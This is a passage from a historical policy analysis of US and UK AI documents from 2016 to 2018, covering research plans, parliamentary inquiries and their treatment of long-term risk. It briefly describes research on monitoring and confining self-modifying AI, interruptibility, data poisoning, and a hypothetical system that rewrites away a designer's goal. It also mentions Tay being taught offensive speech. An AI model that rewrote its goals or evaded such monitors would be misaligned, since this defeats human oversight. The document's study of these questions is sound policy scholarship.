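| 2. Human-AI collaboration | Systems that work with people instead of replacing them | 4 |
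| 3. Ethical, legal and societal implications | Fair and accountable systems that follow social norms | 3 |
| 4. Safety and security | Systems that people can rely on, control and defend | 5 |
| 5. Shared data and test environments | Good public data for training and testing | 3 |
| 6. Standards and benchmarks | Common ways to measure AI | 4 |
| 7. Workforce | Better knowledge of how many AI researchers the country needs | None |

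The order does not show which strategies matter most, and the task force did not rank them in any other way.

The plan ends with two recommendations. The first is for agencies to work through NITRD on a framework for carrying out Strategies 1 to 6, taking account of each agency's mission and budget. The task force added that new funding programmes "may need to be established" and that NITRD should consider forming a working group on AI. The second is to study the AI research workforce, for which no official figures existed.

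### Strategy 4: why AI is hard to make safe

The task force gave four reasons why engineers find it hard to guarantee that an AI system is safe:

- **Complex surroundings.** A system may face so many possible situations that nobody can test them all, and some of them will be situations its designers never considered.
- **Emergent behaviour.** A system that goes on learning after its release may learn mostly without supervision, which makes its later behaviour hard to predict.
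- **Goal misspecification.** People find it difficult to translate what they want into computer instructions, so the programmed goal may differ from the intended one.
- **Human-machine interaction.** The people using a system affect how well it works. A driver-assistance feature that is safe with an attentive driver may be dangerous with one who is reading a phone.

Goal misspecification is another name for the value alignment problem. It applies equally to Amodei's cleaning robot and to a superintelligent machine, and the task force did not limit it to either.

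Four of the five lines of research under Strategy 4 concern ordinary products. The first is explanation, which doctors need to justify a diagnosis. People can follow how a decision tree reaches an answer, because it uses a series of simple tests, but decision trees are generally less accurate than deep learning. The task force wanted researchers to build systems that can explain their own results.

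The task force next said that people trust complex systems, such as a car's manual controls, when they can see how the system operates, accept its outputs, evaluate it, rely on it to act as they intended, and recover control when they want to. The ability to recover control is close to Bostrom's interruptibility, but the task force discussed it only as a feature of good product design.

As part of verification and validation, the task force asked for ways to detect, diagnose and repair malfunctions. Systems that run unattended for long periods may have to do this themselves. NASA already had a program that monitored the space shuttle and the International Space Station for unusual readings. Lockheed Martin spent $70,000 testing a version of it on a military transport plane and almost immediately saved ten times that amount through lower maintenance costs and fewer delays.

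The remaining near-term concern was deliberate attacks. An attacker can contaminate a system's training data, alter its algorithm, or slightly change an object so that the system fails to recognise it, as when a person wears prosthetics to fool facial recognition.

### Long-term safety and value alignment

The fifth line of research has the heading "Achieving long-term AI safety and value-alignment". It consists of two sentences, 93 words in all.

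According to the first sentence, AI systems may eventually be capable of "recursive self-improvement", which NITRD defined as software making substantial changes to itself without human programmers. For example, an AI system that manages a hospital's supplies might rewrite its own software to work faster. This differs slightly from the intelligence explosion in the October report, in which one machine designs a better machine. The second sentence lists four things that researchers should develop to keep such systems safe.

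A self-monitoring architecture would check after each rewrite that the system still behaved as its designers originally wanted. For example, it would raise an alarm if the new version stopped keeping a reserve of rare blood types to save money. Under confinement, engineers would keep the new version away from real orders until they had finished evaluating it. Through value learning, the system would infer what the staff wanted from their actions, such as a pharmacist's habit of refusing a cheap substitute. The fourth item, a value framework "provably resistant to self-modification", would require a mathematical proof that no rewrite could remove the system's goals.

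These four ideas depend on one another. A system that can rewrite itself could also rewrite a monitor inside it, so self-monitoring is only as reliable as the protection around the monitor. Value learning and resistance to change can conflict. A system that learns what people want has to revise its conclusions when they are wrong, but if engineers protect the wrong goal against every change, nobody can correct it later. Interruptibility would help by letting people stop the system and fix the mistake. The task force covered the four ideas in two sentences and did not discuss these connections.

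The passage has no references of its own. A footnote to the introduction of the five lines of research cites four works on AI safety generally:

- "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", the paper by Amodei and colleagues about the cleaning robot.
- "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence", by Stuart Russell, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark. This is the research agenda that accompanied the Future of Life Institute's open letter of January 2015, and the task force also quoted from it in Strategy 3.
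- "Rise of Concerns about AI", an article by Tom Dietterich and Eric Horvitz, who both spoke at meetings connected with the White House workshops.
- "Responses to catastrophic AGI risk", a survey by Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy of proposals for dealing with dangerous general AI. The footnote misspells Yampolskiy's name and reduces Sotala's to initials.

The task force therefore drew on both mainstream researchers and writers worried about long-term risk. This makes the passage more than a token mention, but a funding official could not learn from its two sentences which of the four ideas was most promising or how much any of them would cost.

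### Strategy 1: research on general AI

The plan also calls for research that would bring general AI closer. It describes the history of AI as three waves. In the first, programmers wrote rules by hand. The second, which began in the 2000s, was machine learning. The plan describes the field as being at the start of a possible third wave, in which systems would explain their results and go beyond narrow AI by applying past experience to new kinds of problems.

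Strategy 1 includes "general-purpose artificial intelligence" among its nine lines of research. The National Science and Technology Council described systems that would learn from people as well as from experience, and cited AlphaGo as an example of AI that is not general. The passage on general AI is about 240 words long, more than two and a half times the length of the one on long-term safety. A separate line of research covers "human-like" AI, which would learn from a few examples, as people do, and explain its reasoning in terms people understand.

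The plan also calls for research on AI that improves the computers on which AI runs. The task force expected hardware and software to improve each other and presented this purely as an engineering gain. It did not connect this feedback to the warning about self-improvement. The feedback is much weaker than a program rewriting its own code, but it might have been worth mentioning there.

Someone worried about long-term risk could object that the government proposed speeding up general AI before anyone knew how to control it. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which Matheny founded in 2019, later took a similar position. When the government asked for advice on updating the plan, CSET's *Recommendations to OSTP on the National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* began by urging officials to "adopt caution" about long-term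 research that could produce general-purpose or human-like AI.

The task force had reasonable grounds for supporting both kinds of research. Some of the work serves both purposes, since a system that can explain its reasons is more useful and easier to check. General AI also looked far away, and companies and other governments would work on it whatever Washington did. But these arguments do not show that the work on control will be ready first, and the task force did not say that it should be.

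The plan's evidence about basic research suggests that safety work needed an early start. The task force argued for long-term funding of AI in general by pointing out that the foundations of the World Wide Web and deep learning dated from the 1960s and that researchers needed about 30 years to turn them into working technology. If research on controlling advanced AI took as long, a programme that began in 2016 would produce usable methods in about 2046, but the median respondent to Müller and Bostrom's survey gave general AI an even chance of arriving by 2040.

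### The two October documents compared

The October report and the research plan are about the same length, and the NSTC published them together, but they treat long-term risk differently.

| Point of comparison | The October report | The research plan |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the main passage on superintelligence or self-improving AI | About 345 words | 93 words |
| Worst outcome described | Human extinction | None |
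| Arrival of general AI | Not for at least decades, by the consensus of private-sector experts | Decades away according to most researchers, but "no general consensus" |
| Effect on current policy | "Little impact" | Not discussed |
| Research topics for controlling such systems | None specific to them | Four |
| What agencies should do | Watch for milestones, fund basic research | Fund research in all the areas, with no area assigned to an agency |

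The October report is more frank about the danger than the research plan, acknowledging the fear that superintelligence might leave humans "extinct at worst". The plan treats self-improving software as a technical problem and lists work that might solve it. It does not describe any catastrophe or use the word "superintelligence".

The plan was more useful than the October report to anyone who wanted the government to act. A scientist could quote it in a grant application, and an official could cite it to justify funding research on confinement or value learning. The October report said only in general terms that such research was worthwhile. It discussed reward hacking and the other problems of the cleaning robot at length, but as problems of current AI.

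Strategy 6 of the plan calls for standard tests, including comparisons with human performance. These tests could also have supported the October report's recommendations on monitoring. But the task force was thinking of products and industrial standards, and it did not propose a test of how general a system's abilities were.

### The money

The National Science and Technology Council put federal spending on unclassified research in "AI-related technologies" at about $1.1 billion in 2015 and an estimated $1.2 billion in 2016. Neither October document breaks these totals down by agency or strategy, or gives a figure for safety research.

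The totals are also less precise than they look. They leave out classified work, although the National Security Agency and IARPA both had seats on the task force. "AI-related technologies" is a loose category, so one agency might count a robotics project that another would leave out.

The missing breakdown matters because the task force wanted officials to use the plan to track federal spending. An official checking in 2018 whether federal spending on AI safety had risen would have needed a figure for 2015 or 2016.

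### Priorities without budgets or duties

Biegel and Kurose, who co-chaired the NITRD subcommittee, wrote in their covering letter that the plan did not "define specific research agendas for individual Federal agencies". Agencies would follow their own missions and budgets while coordinating so that federal research as a whole matched the plan.

This arrangement makes nobody responsible for the gaps. If the National Science Foundation expects DARPA to pay for research on confinement, DARPA expects IARPA to do it, and IARPA has other plans, then no federal research covers confinement, but no agency has failed in a duty. MITRE (2018), a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, made a similar criticism when officials asked for comments on the plan. It quoted the passage about agencies' research agendas and said that such statements had "limited its effectiveness".

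The criticism is fair, but the task force could not have done much more, because it had no money to distribute. A detailed list of duties might also have failed to win the approval of sixteen agencies with very different missions. Still, Parker and Matheny both ran organisations that awarded research grants and contracts, and so did other members' agencies, so they could have acted on the plan without waiting for instructions.

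Some of the arrangements for carrying out the plan came later. In December 2018 Parker, by then at OSTP under President Donald Trump, said that the new administration was "very pleased with the gist" of the plan, according to Federal News Network. More than two years after the plan came out, she was still promising a process for tracking progress. By June 2019 the government had an interagency working group on AI research, according to slides from the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (2019). The seven strategies lasted, and NITRD's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan 2023 Update* (2023) kept relevant text from 2016.

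The lack of agency duties probably hurt long-term safety more than most other subjects. The Department of Transportation needs reliable self-driving cars and the National Institutes of Health needs accurate medical software, so both have reasons to fund much of Strategy 4 without being told to. No agency's mission obviously included keeping self-improving software under control. Officials could easily pass over long-term safety, as Garris did in his slides. His summary of Strategy 1 includes general AI, but his summary of Strategy 4 mentions only explanation, trust, verification and security.

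## The House of Commons inquiry, 2016–2017

While US officials were drafting their report and research plan, the Commons Science and Technology Committee was taking evidence on many of the same subjects. The inquiry's report, *Robotics and artificial intelligence* (2016), states that the committee chose the subject because the government, when asked, could not produce a short statement of the evidence behind its AI policy. AlphaGo is not part of this explanation, and the report does not give the date of the committee's request.

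The call for evidence listed four subjects: the effect of robotics and AI on jobs and skills, whether the UK was making the most of them, whether its research funding kept it at the forefront, and the social, legal and ethical issues. Long-term risk fitted only under the last of these. Huw Price used that heading to write about the long term in *The Future of Artificial Intelligence*. Price, a Cambridge philosopher, had founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk with the astronomer Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn of Skype.

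### The written evidence

The committee received 67 submissions from 65 senders, because Innovate UK and Rose Luckin, an education researcher at University College London, each sent two. Eighteen senders were individuals, 13 of them with the title Dr or Professor. The others included Google DeepMind, Microsoft, BAE Systems, the Law Society, universities, charities and the business department. A group of 61 primary school pupils ranked helping disabled people to move and walk first among uses for robots.

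At least four submissions, or 6 per cent, came from people or groups who worked on long-term risk. Price sent one, and four research groups sent another jointly. One of the four, the Global Priorities Project, also wrote separately, partly about jobs. Owen Cotton-Barratt of the Future of Humanity Institute sent one of his own.

The committee took its working definition of AI from Karran's *Artificial Intelligence in the UK* (2016), written for Transpolitica, a futurist think tank. The definition describes software that "specializes in a single area or task". The members offered this as a description of AI at the time, which was fair, but it covered only narrow AI.

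### The hearings: jobs

The committee heard 12 witnesses, none of them a minister. The transcript of the first hearing, the Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2016), is dated 24 May, the day of the White House workshop in Seattle. Its second set of *Oral evidence* (2016) is dated 28 June, the day of the public workshop in Pittsburgh.

Matt Warman, a Conservative, asked who would suffer while the economy adjusted, even if automation eventually created more jobs than it destroyed. Philip Nelson, who chaired Research Councils UK, the umbrella body for the public research funders, cited a London School of Economics study that found robots caused no overall loss of employment, but that some lower-skilled jobs declined.

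At the second hearing, Angus Knowles-Cutler of the consultancy Deloitte said that technology had destroyed about 800,000 British jobs in 15 years and directly or indirectly created 3.5 million, which paid £10,000 more on average. Deloitte and two Oxford researchers, Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, estimated that machines could take over about 35 per cent of jobs in the next 10 to 20 years. Jobs paying £30,000 or less were five times as vulnerable as those paying £100,000 or more.

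Knowles-Cutler pointed out that the 35 per cent figure reflected only what the technology could do, not cost or political resistance. His historical figures should be read with equal caution, because wording as broad as "directly or indirectly" makes it possible to attribute much of the growth in any expanding economy to technology.

He also recalled his first job, as a graduate analyst in 1985, when a day's work took him 12 hours with a hand calculator and the help of six librarians. A new graduate recently did the same work in 40 minutes, yet his industry had grown. Osborne gave a counterexample. Word processors could not make coffee or chat with colleagues as typists did, but they did enough of the work to abolish the typing pool. Osborne expected plenty of new jobs but worried about their pay, since a lorry driver who loses his job to an autonomous vehicle may find only worse-paid service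 work.

Graham Stringer, a Labour member, asked why the national productivity figures showed none of these gains. Knowles-Cutler suggested that employers with a ready supply of cheap labour had less reason to buy machines. Mike Wilson of ABB Robotics, which makes industrial robots, said British manufacturers used about 31 robots per 10,000 employees, compared with about 160 in Germany. This evidence suggested that Britain's immediate problem was too little automation.

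### The hearings: safety

Jim Dowd, also Labour, asked how anyone could be sure that a system that keeps learning will learn what its designers intended. Nick Jennings, representing the Royal Society's working group on machine learning, said that engineers can prove some things about fixed software, but that scientists did not know how to do the same in general for systems that adapt.

Osborne blamed his own field, where researchers had competed for slightly better results on well-defined tasks, such as labelling photographs, and had treated understanding the resulting programs as secondary. He criticised deep learning in particular because its results were hard to verify. Stephen Muggleton of Imperial College London made a similar point about AlphaGo, saying that only the human player could explain what had happened after the match.

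Dave Coplin of Microsoft answered questions about Tay, a chatbot that learned from its conversations. Microsoft had released Tay in March 2016 and withdrawn it after 16 hours because users had taught it to make offensive remarks. Its similar chatbot in China, Xiaoice, had held more than 40 million conversations without trouble. Dowd asked whether none of Microsoft's clever staff had foreseen the problem with Tay. Coplin replied that engineers absorbed in a technical achievement do not expect people to misuse it, and that Tay, as a research project, had not gone through the checks that a product would.

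The evidence about Microsoft's chatbot Tay was the most useful the committee heard on safety, though the committee left Tay out of its report. The evidence showed that a system's good behaviour in one setting does not reliably predict its behaviour in another, and that a company could release a learning system to the public without its normal checks.

Nicola Blackwood, the chair, asked whether responsibility for an AI system's mistakes should fall on the programmer or the person using it. Coplin thought the people who make an algorithm should answer for its results and let others inspect its rules. When Blackwood asked how far Microsoft had got with verifying systems that learn, he said he was not familiar with the specifics.

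The witnesses disagreed mostly about when to regulate. Nelson wanted something like the Civil Aviation Authority for driverless cars, arguing that people trust aircraft partly because a regulator oversees them and investigators examine every crash. Rob Buckingham, who directed RACE, the UK Atomic Energy Authority's robotics centre, warned against imposing red tape before anyone knew what the problems were. Jennings suggested regulating uses instead of techniques, since the same method might steer a car or recognise speech on a phone.

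### The hearings: weapons

The Ministry of Defence had promised that British weapons would always be under "human control". Tania Mathias asked Richard Moyes of Article 36, a group that campaigns for controls on weapons, why he wanted to add the word "meaningful". He answered with examples that a government could all describe as human control. A commander may choose one vehicle for a weapon to hit, or may send the weapon into a limited area to hit any vehicle of a certain type. In a more extreme case, the weapon searches a wide region for a long time for any target on a stored list of types, and the commander cannot predict where it will strike.

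Moyes also saw a legal problem, because international humanitarian law requires commanders to judge whether each attack is proportionate. If one "attack" could spread across several towns, a commander would be making a single judgement about people and places nobody had looked at. Moyes therefore wanted a new international rule. He accepted that autonomy could make weapons more accurate, and he had no moral objection to a weapon that switched itself off when it detected a red cross on a nearby vehicle.

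The government maintained that existing law was sufficient. The committee set out both positions in its report and made no recommendation on weapons.

### The hearings: long-term risk

Blackwood opened the first hearing with Elon Musk's remark about "summoning the demon" and asked how close general AI was. Jennings called it "an extremely long way away". Stringer later apologised for asking what he called the "Terminator" question, which was whether AI might get out of control as it does in the film.

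Buckingham thought it unwise to rule out great changes over a very long time, but said science fiction distracted people from jobs and growth. Jennings said nobody in the room would be troubled by such a thing in their lifetime. When Stringer pressed the witnesses about the more distant future, Nelson replied that regulating the technology properly would prevent those scenarios "right away".

Nelson's answer depended on regulators knowing how to keep a very capable system under control. Minutes earlier, Jennings had told Dowd that scientists could not yet verify adaptive systems in general, so regulators would have had no reliable test to impose.

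Cotton-Barratt, on the next panel, cited surveys of experts with results much like Müller and Bostrom's, which put an even chance of human-level AI between 2040 and 2050. He stressed how uncertain this was. Many people in the room could expect to live to 2050, so he and Jennings disagreed, but no member asked either of them about it.

Chris Green, a Conservative, asked how anyone would design a system whose values matched human moral codes. Cotton-Barratt said researchers were still drawing up agendas for that question. In June, Mathias asked Osborne the same question, and he said the difficulty was understanding what human values are. Machine learning had advanced on tasks with a clear right answer, but he found it much harder to imagine an algorithm that understood everything a person wants.

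### The joint submission on long-term risk

The Future of Humanity Institute, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, the Global Priorities Project and the Future of Life Institute proposed a "Warnock-Style" commission on AI. The Global Priorities Project was a collaboration between the Future of Humanity Institute and the Centre for Effective Altruism.

The philosopher Mary Warnock chaired a government inquiry into human fertilisation and embryology in the early 1980s. It recommended a 14-day limit on keeping human embryos alive in the laboratory and a public body to license the work. Parliament put both into law in 1990. Jennings also praised this model at the hearing and contrasted it with genetically modified crops, where he thought officials had consulted the public too late.

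Warnock's group could study a technique that already existed, since doctors had delivered babies conceived by in vitro fertilisation. A commission on general AI would not have that advantage. Cotton-Barratt addressed this difficulty when Blackwood asked whether it was too early to research how to verify advanced systems. He said it would be too early for most technologies, because research gets easier as the technology gets closer, but he made an exception for AI because its effects could be so extreme.

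He advised the MPs not to attempt definitive laws on long-term questions. When they wrote rules for the technologies of the next few years, they should check that the rules would still work if systems became far more powerful. He also wanted the government to support research by social scientists and lawyers, as well as computer scientists, on the eventual effects of AI. He thought aligning machines with human interests might be easy or hard, and that the government should not assume it would be easy.

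The committee recommended a commission, as the four groups had proposed, but the idea was not theirs alone. Future Advocacy, a campaign group, also asked for one, and Geoff Mulgan of the innovation charity Nesta had published a plan for a "Machine Intelligence Commission" in February 2016, before the inquiry opened.

The committee also adopted some of Cotton-Barratt's language but changed its meaning. He had said that the UK was "world-leading" and had the "intellectual leadership" in research on more general and powerful AI. In its conclusions, the committee called the UK world-leading in considering "the implications of AI" as a whole, and well placed for global intellectual leadership. It left out the expert surveys, value alignment, the advice to write rules that would still work for much stronger systems, and the request to fund research on long-term effects. When the Oxford Martin School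 (2016) announced its researchers' contribution to the inquiry, it also highlighted the report's points on transparency, bias and accountability.

### The report's findings

Four Conservative members and one from the Scottish National Party agreed the text on 13 September 2016. Stringer and Dowd, who had asked most directly about losing control of AI, did not attend. Blackwood had left the chair in July.

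In its report, the Science and Technology Committee found no consensus about whether automation would cause unemployment, and concluded that people would need to retrain throughout their lives. It rightly criticised the government for failing to publish a Digital Strategy that had been due in January 2016. In July the government had also announced that it was winding up the UK Commission for Employment and Skills, the public body that had studied how automation might change work.

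The chapter on ethics covers the following problems:

- **Verification.** Engineers had no clear way to check systems whose behaviour changes as they learn. The committee mentioned the "kill switch" on which DeepMind and Oxford academics were working, which is the interruptibility research that the Future of Humanity Institute had recommended to OSTP. It also cited "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". It presented both as answers to unpredictable behaviour in general, without referring to general AI.
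- **Transparency.** The committee used AlphaGo's famous unexpected move as its example. Nobody could fully explain the move, which did not matter in a board game, but a patient might refuse treatment that a machine could not justify.
- **Bias.** Koene and Hatada, two researchers at Nottingham, had warned the committee that cultural bias can enter a system through the choice of training data. The members found it unclear how much attention designers were giving to this.
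- **Accountability.** The Law Society pointed out that if Parliament left driverless cars to the courts, judges could develop the law only after something had gone wrong. The government had proposed extending compulsory motor insurance to cover drivers who had handed control to the car.

In its discussion of transparency, the committee stated too confidently that the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, due to take effect in 2018, would create a "right to explanation" for automated decisions. The Oxford researchers Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued in a 2017 paper that the regulation gives people only a limited right to information about how such systems work.

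The committee judged it "too soon" for regulations covering the whole AI sector, but thought that scrutiny of the ethical, legal and social questions should begin immediately. The trade body techUK had warned that heavy regulation could stifle innovation, but Innovate UK had reported that researchers and companies wanted a legal and ethical framework so that they could plan. The committee's position is reasonable because one set of rules would have to fit both spam filters and surgical robots. It is harder to reconcile with the committee's complaint, early in the report, that policymakers usually examine new technologies too late to influence them. The committee relied on a new commission to notice when it was time to regulate.

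### The commission on AI and the RAS council

The committee recommended a standing Commission on Artificial Intelligence at the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science. The commission would set principles for developing and using AI, and its members would include lawyers, philosophers, scientists, companies, campaign groups and the public. It would also advise the government on "any regulation required on limits to" the progression of AI. That wording would have let the commission consider stopping some kinds of research, which goes further than anything the October report recommended. But the committee did not explain the wording or propose a budget, powers or timetable for the commission.

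The committee was angrier about robotics, because the government had not set up the RAS Leadership Council it had promised. Buckingham told the MPs that "it did not happen". The business department said that "things have moved on". Its secretary of state by then was Greg Clark, who had made the promise as science minister. The committee asked for the council "without further delay", and for a national RAS strategy with government funding and a national institute. It had good reason to worry about money, because the Prime Minister's science advisers had calculated that 80 per cent of funding for RAS research came from the EU, which Britain had voted to leave in June.

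### What the report says about general AI

The report has 99 numbered paragraphs but discusses general AI in only three sentences of its introduction. It states that nobody has yet developed general AI "akin to human intelligence", and that people still debate when it might arrive and whether it is possible at all. It then quotes a 2014 article by Stephen Hawking, Stuart Russell and two other scientists, who wrote that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction would be a mistake, "and potentially our worst mistake ever".

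The committee did not explain why the mistake could be so serious. It did not describe machines escaping human control or any catastrophe, and the words "existential risk" appear only in the name of the Cambridge centre. A reader new to the subject could think Hawking was warning against underestimating a useful technology. The passage is shorter than the research plan's 93 words on long-term safety and, unlike them, proposes no research.

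The report gives AlphaGo more space, and the match clearly affected how the MPs described AI. The introduction calls AlphaGo's victory a "watershed moment", and an annex describes a visit that Blackwood, Warman and Victoria Borwick made to DeepMind on 6 June. Mustafa Suleyman and Demis Hassabis, two of the company's founders, discussed AlphaGo's training, DeepMind's work in hospitals, ethics and safety.

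### The Turing Institute's letter and the government's reply

The Alan Turing Institute wrote to the committee on 21 October, nine days after the report came out. According to Tech Monitor, the institute welcomed the report and offered to take a leading role. The offer was a small step towards an ethics board for AI, since the institute was the proposed host and the government had not agreed to anything, though Tech Monitor called it a big step.

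On the day the report appeared, the Royal Society (2016) drew attention to a review of data governance it was conducting with the British Academy. On 30 November the Prime Minister, Theresa May, wrote to her science advisers about their separate report on robotics and AI. In the letter, published by 10 Downing Street (2016), she acknowledged the committee's case for better coordination through a government strategy and promised to develop high-level skills.

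The government's formal response followed on 16 January 2017. Parliament now lists it as *Robotics and artificial intelligence* (2017), under the name of the successor committee, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee. The table gives the government's position on each recommendation, as stated in its evidence, May's letter or the response.

| Recommendation | The government's position |
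|---|---|
| Publish a Digital Strategy without delay | Committed to developing high-level skills, with the strategy a year overdue |
| Set up a standing commission on AI at the Turing Institute | Would work with the national academies, the Turing Institute and others on ethics and governance, and draw on expertise for principles and regulation |
| Give the commission a broad membership and start a wide public dialogue | Saw public dialogue as a way to understand people's concerns |
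| Set up a RAS Leadership Council, a national strategy and an institute | Had appointed an official to lead on RAS and begun meetings of senior officials, and would use its coming Industrial Strategy instead |

None of these positions commits the government to the commission or the council. In a statement published by the Royal Society (2017), Ottoline Leyser and Genevra Richardson, who co-chaired the data governance review, welcomed the government's signal that it would draw on expertise to find the best principles and "the soundest regulation". They had reason to welcome this because their own review was about to offer that expertise. The government later announced a different body, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation.

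### The comparison by Cath and colleagues

In *Artificial Intelligence and the 'Good Society'* (2017), Corinne Cath, Wachter, Mittelstadt, Mariarosaria Taddeo and Floridi compared the Commons report with the White House's October report and a European Parliament report on robotics. They concluded that all three adequately addressed various ethical, social and economic topics but lacked an overall political vision and a long-term strategy for a "good AI society". The strategy they had in mind was a direction for society as a whole, not protection against long-term risk.

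The praise is a little generous to the Commons committee. It described the ethical problems clearly, but it left most of them to a commission that did not exist, and it discussed weapons and privacy without making any new recommendation.

The text supports the criticism about vision. In three of the four recommendations, the committee asked others to write a strategy or a set of principles, and the fourth concerns who should sit on the commission. The committee wanted "socially beneficial" AI but did not define the term. In its defence, a select committee's job is to scrutinise the government, and this committee's main complaint was that ministers had no strategy either.

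Cath and colleagues suggested building the missing vision around human dignity. The word "dignity" does not appear in the Commons report. Dignity would give politicians a reason to forbid some uses of AI, such as weapons that choose their own human targets, even when they work well. It would help engineers less, because a program is easier to test for bias than for respect for dignity.

They also proposed an independent council on AI and data ethics, with members from many fields. The committee's proposed commission would have had a similar membership, and as a permanent body it could have developed a strategy over time. Its independence was less secure, because it would be based at the Turing Institute, which depended partly on public research money and worked with companies. The committee did not say how the commission would avoid their influence. Floridi knew the institute well because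 he chaired its data ethics group.

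## The House of Lords inquiry, 2017–2018

The House of Lords took up AI less than six months after the government answered the Commons report. On 29 June 2017 it appointed a temporary select committee of 13 members, which had to report by 31 March 2018, according to UK Parliament's *Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence appointed by House of Lords* (2017). Tim Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer and partner in the law firm DLA Piper, chaired the committee. The other members included the sociologist Anthony Giddens, the science writer Matt Ridley, the film producer David Puttnam and the Bishop of Oxford.

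### The call for evidence

The committee published its call for evidence on 19 July and gave people seven weeks to reply (UK Parliament, *What are the implications of artificial intelligence?*, 2017). It asked eleven questions and wanted short answers with "pragmatic solutions". The questions covered public understanding, jobs, the data held by large companies, ethics, regulation, and when it was acceptable for people not to know how an AI system reached its decisions.

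None of the questions mentioned general AI or superintelligence, but the first asked how AI was likely to develop over the next 5, 10 and 20 years. The 20-year period ended in 2037, and the median respondent to Müller and Bostrom's survey gave general AI an even chance of arriving by 2040. People submitting evidence could write about long-term risk under the first question or the one on ethics.

The inquiry was much larger than the one in the Commons. The committee received 223 pieces of written evidence and heard 57 witnesses, compared with 67 and 12 for the Commons committee, according to the House of Lords' *AI in the UK* (2018). It held 22 evidence sessions between October and December 2017. Members also visited DeepMind, Microsoft's laboratory in Cambridge and the BBC, and a data science company taught them to program a neural network.

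### The Hall–Pesenti review and the new public bodies

The government was making its own AI policy while the committee sat. In March 2017 it announced an independent review of the British AI industry as part of its Digital Strategy, which the Commons committee had criticised for being late. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at the University of Southampton, and Jérôme Pesenti, then chief executive of the London company BenevolentAI, led the review with a staff of civil servants. In November 2018 a minister told peers that the House had surely set up its committee for the same reason the government had commissioned the review (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence (Select Committee Report)*, 2018).

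Hall and Pesenti published their report on 15 October 2017, two days before the committee's third evidence session. Its brief was commercial and did not cover long-term risk. Its 18 recommendations, on skills, data, research and wider use of AI, were meant to make the UK the best place in the world for businesses developing AI.

They proposed "data trusts", standard agreements under which organisations can share data safely. For example, several hospitals might let a company train a program on their scans under a single set of terms, instead of each negotiating separately. They also wanted a council to coordinate the industry and a national institute for AI.

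The government took up these ideas in its Industrial Strategy of 27 November 2017, and added a body for ethics.

| Body | Planned role |
|---|---|
| AI Council | Leadership of the sector by industry |
| Government Office for AI | Civil servants from the business and digital departments, who would support the council and manage policy |
| Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation | Advice to the government on safe and ethical uses of data and AI |
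| Alan Turing Institute | National research centre for AI, as well as for data science |

Matt Hancock, the digital minister, told the Lords committee that he did not want the Turing Institute to do the thinking on ethics as well, because he wanted it to be free to take industrial sponsorship and work directly for companies. This was a good reason to reject the Commons committee's proposal to place a standing commission on AI there.

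Hancock modelled the new centre on the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, the licensing body that grew out of Mary Warnock's inquiry. The groups that wrote to the Commons committee about long-term risk had pointed to the same inquiry. But Hancock said his centre would not be a regulator, whereas the fertilisation authority can stop research it considers wrong by refusing a licence.

### What the committee heard about general AI

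Nick Bostrom was one of the first three witnesses, alongside Hall and Michael Wooldridge, the head of computer science at Oxford. Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute sent written evidence, as did the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a Cambridge-based group that studies the opportunities and risks of AI over the coming decades. Including a joint paper by five researchers, at least seven submissions came from people or groups who worked on long-term risk. Those seven made up about 3 per cent of the total, half the share in the Commons inquiry, and some may have been about other subjects.

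The committee drew on these groups when discussing nearer-term dangers. In its chapter on risks, it cited the Future of Humanity Institute on "spear phishing", in which a criminal tailors a fraudulent email to one victim. This takes a lot of work by hand, but AI could do it for thousands of victims at once. Researchers at the Leverhulme Centre told members that about 1 per cent of AI research on applications with a high risk of misuse should remain unpublished. They also warned that countries competing to build better AI might neglect safety and ethics. This warning is closer to long-term risk, and Nate Soares had made a similar point to OSTP in 2016 when he asked developers to cooperate to avoid a race.

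Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, and John Naughton, a technology writer at Cambridge, told the committee that talk of superintelligence drew attention to a remote threat and away from immediate ones. Walsh also blamed Hollywood and careless journalism for public fears of AI, as did the online grocer Ocado and the Foundation for Responsible Robotics. Several witnesses worried about a public backlash like the one against genetically modified crops.

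Companies and researchers who depend on public goodwill have an obvious interest in calming people down. That does not explain the views of Walsh, who had campaigned against autonomous weapons, or of the foundation, which told the committee that the government should act immediately to prevent biased algorithms from causing injustice. Both were worried about the AI that already existed.

Their argument is about how people should divide their attention, and it does not show that superintelligence is unlikely or harmless. It is also weaker in a parliamentary inquiry than in a newspaper, because an editor may have room for only one story about AI, while a committee with nine months and 420 numbered paragraphs could have discussed both kinds of risk.

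The committee relied on Wooldridge's written evidence that there had been "little to no progress" towards general AI. This was a fair description of 2017, when every successful system was narrow, and a good reason for members to spend most of their time on narrow AI. But it was weak evidence about the next 20 years, which they had asked about.

Witnesses also blamed people within the field for the confusion. Kathleen Richardson and Nika Mahnič said that scientists exaggerated what AI could do in order to win grants. David Spiegelhalter, the president of the Royal Statistical Society, complained of "utter puff" in the media but thought researchers were responsible for correcting it. Sarah O'Connor of the Financial Times said that an article with robots or AI in its headline was sure to get twice as many clicks.

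### The committee's conclusion on superintelligence

The committee wrote in its summary that many of the hopes and fears about AI were "out of kilter with reality". Its members had discussed superintelligent machines and a world without work, but they believed the real opportunities and risks were "far more mundane, yet still pressing".

The committee's claim is stronger than the evidence supports. Walsh and Naughton had described superintelligence as a remote threat, meaning one that may come later. The committee contrasted it with "real" risks, as if a distant danger were imaginary. It did not say how likely it thought superintelligence was, or what would change its mind.

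The judgement is also missing from the 74 numbered conclusions and recommendations, to which the government was expected to reply. None of the 74 mentions general AI or superintelligence. The chapter on risks has three parts, on legal liability, criminal misuse and autonomous weapons, and none is about loss of control.

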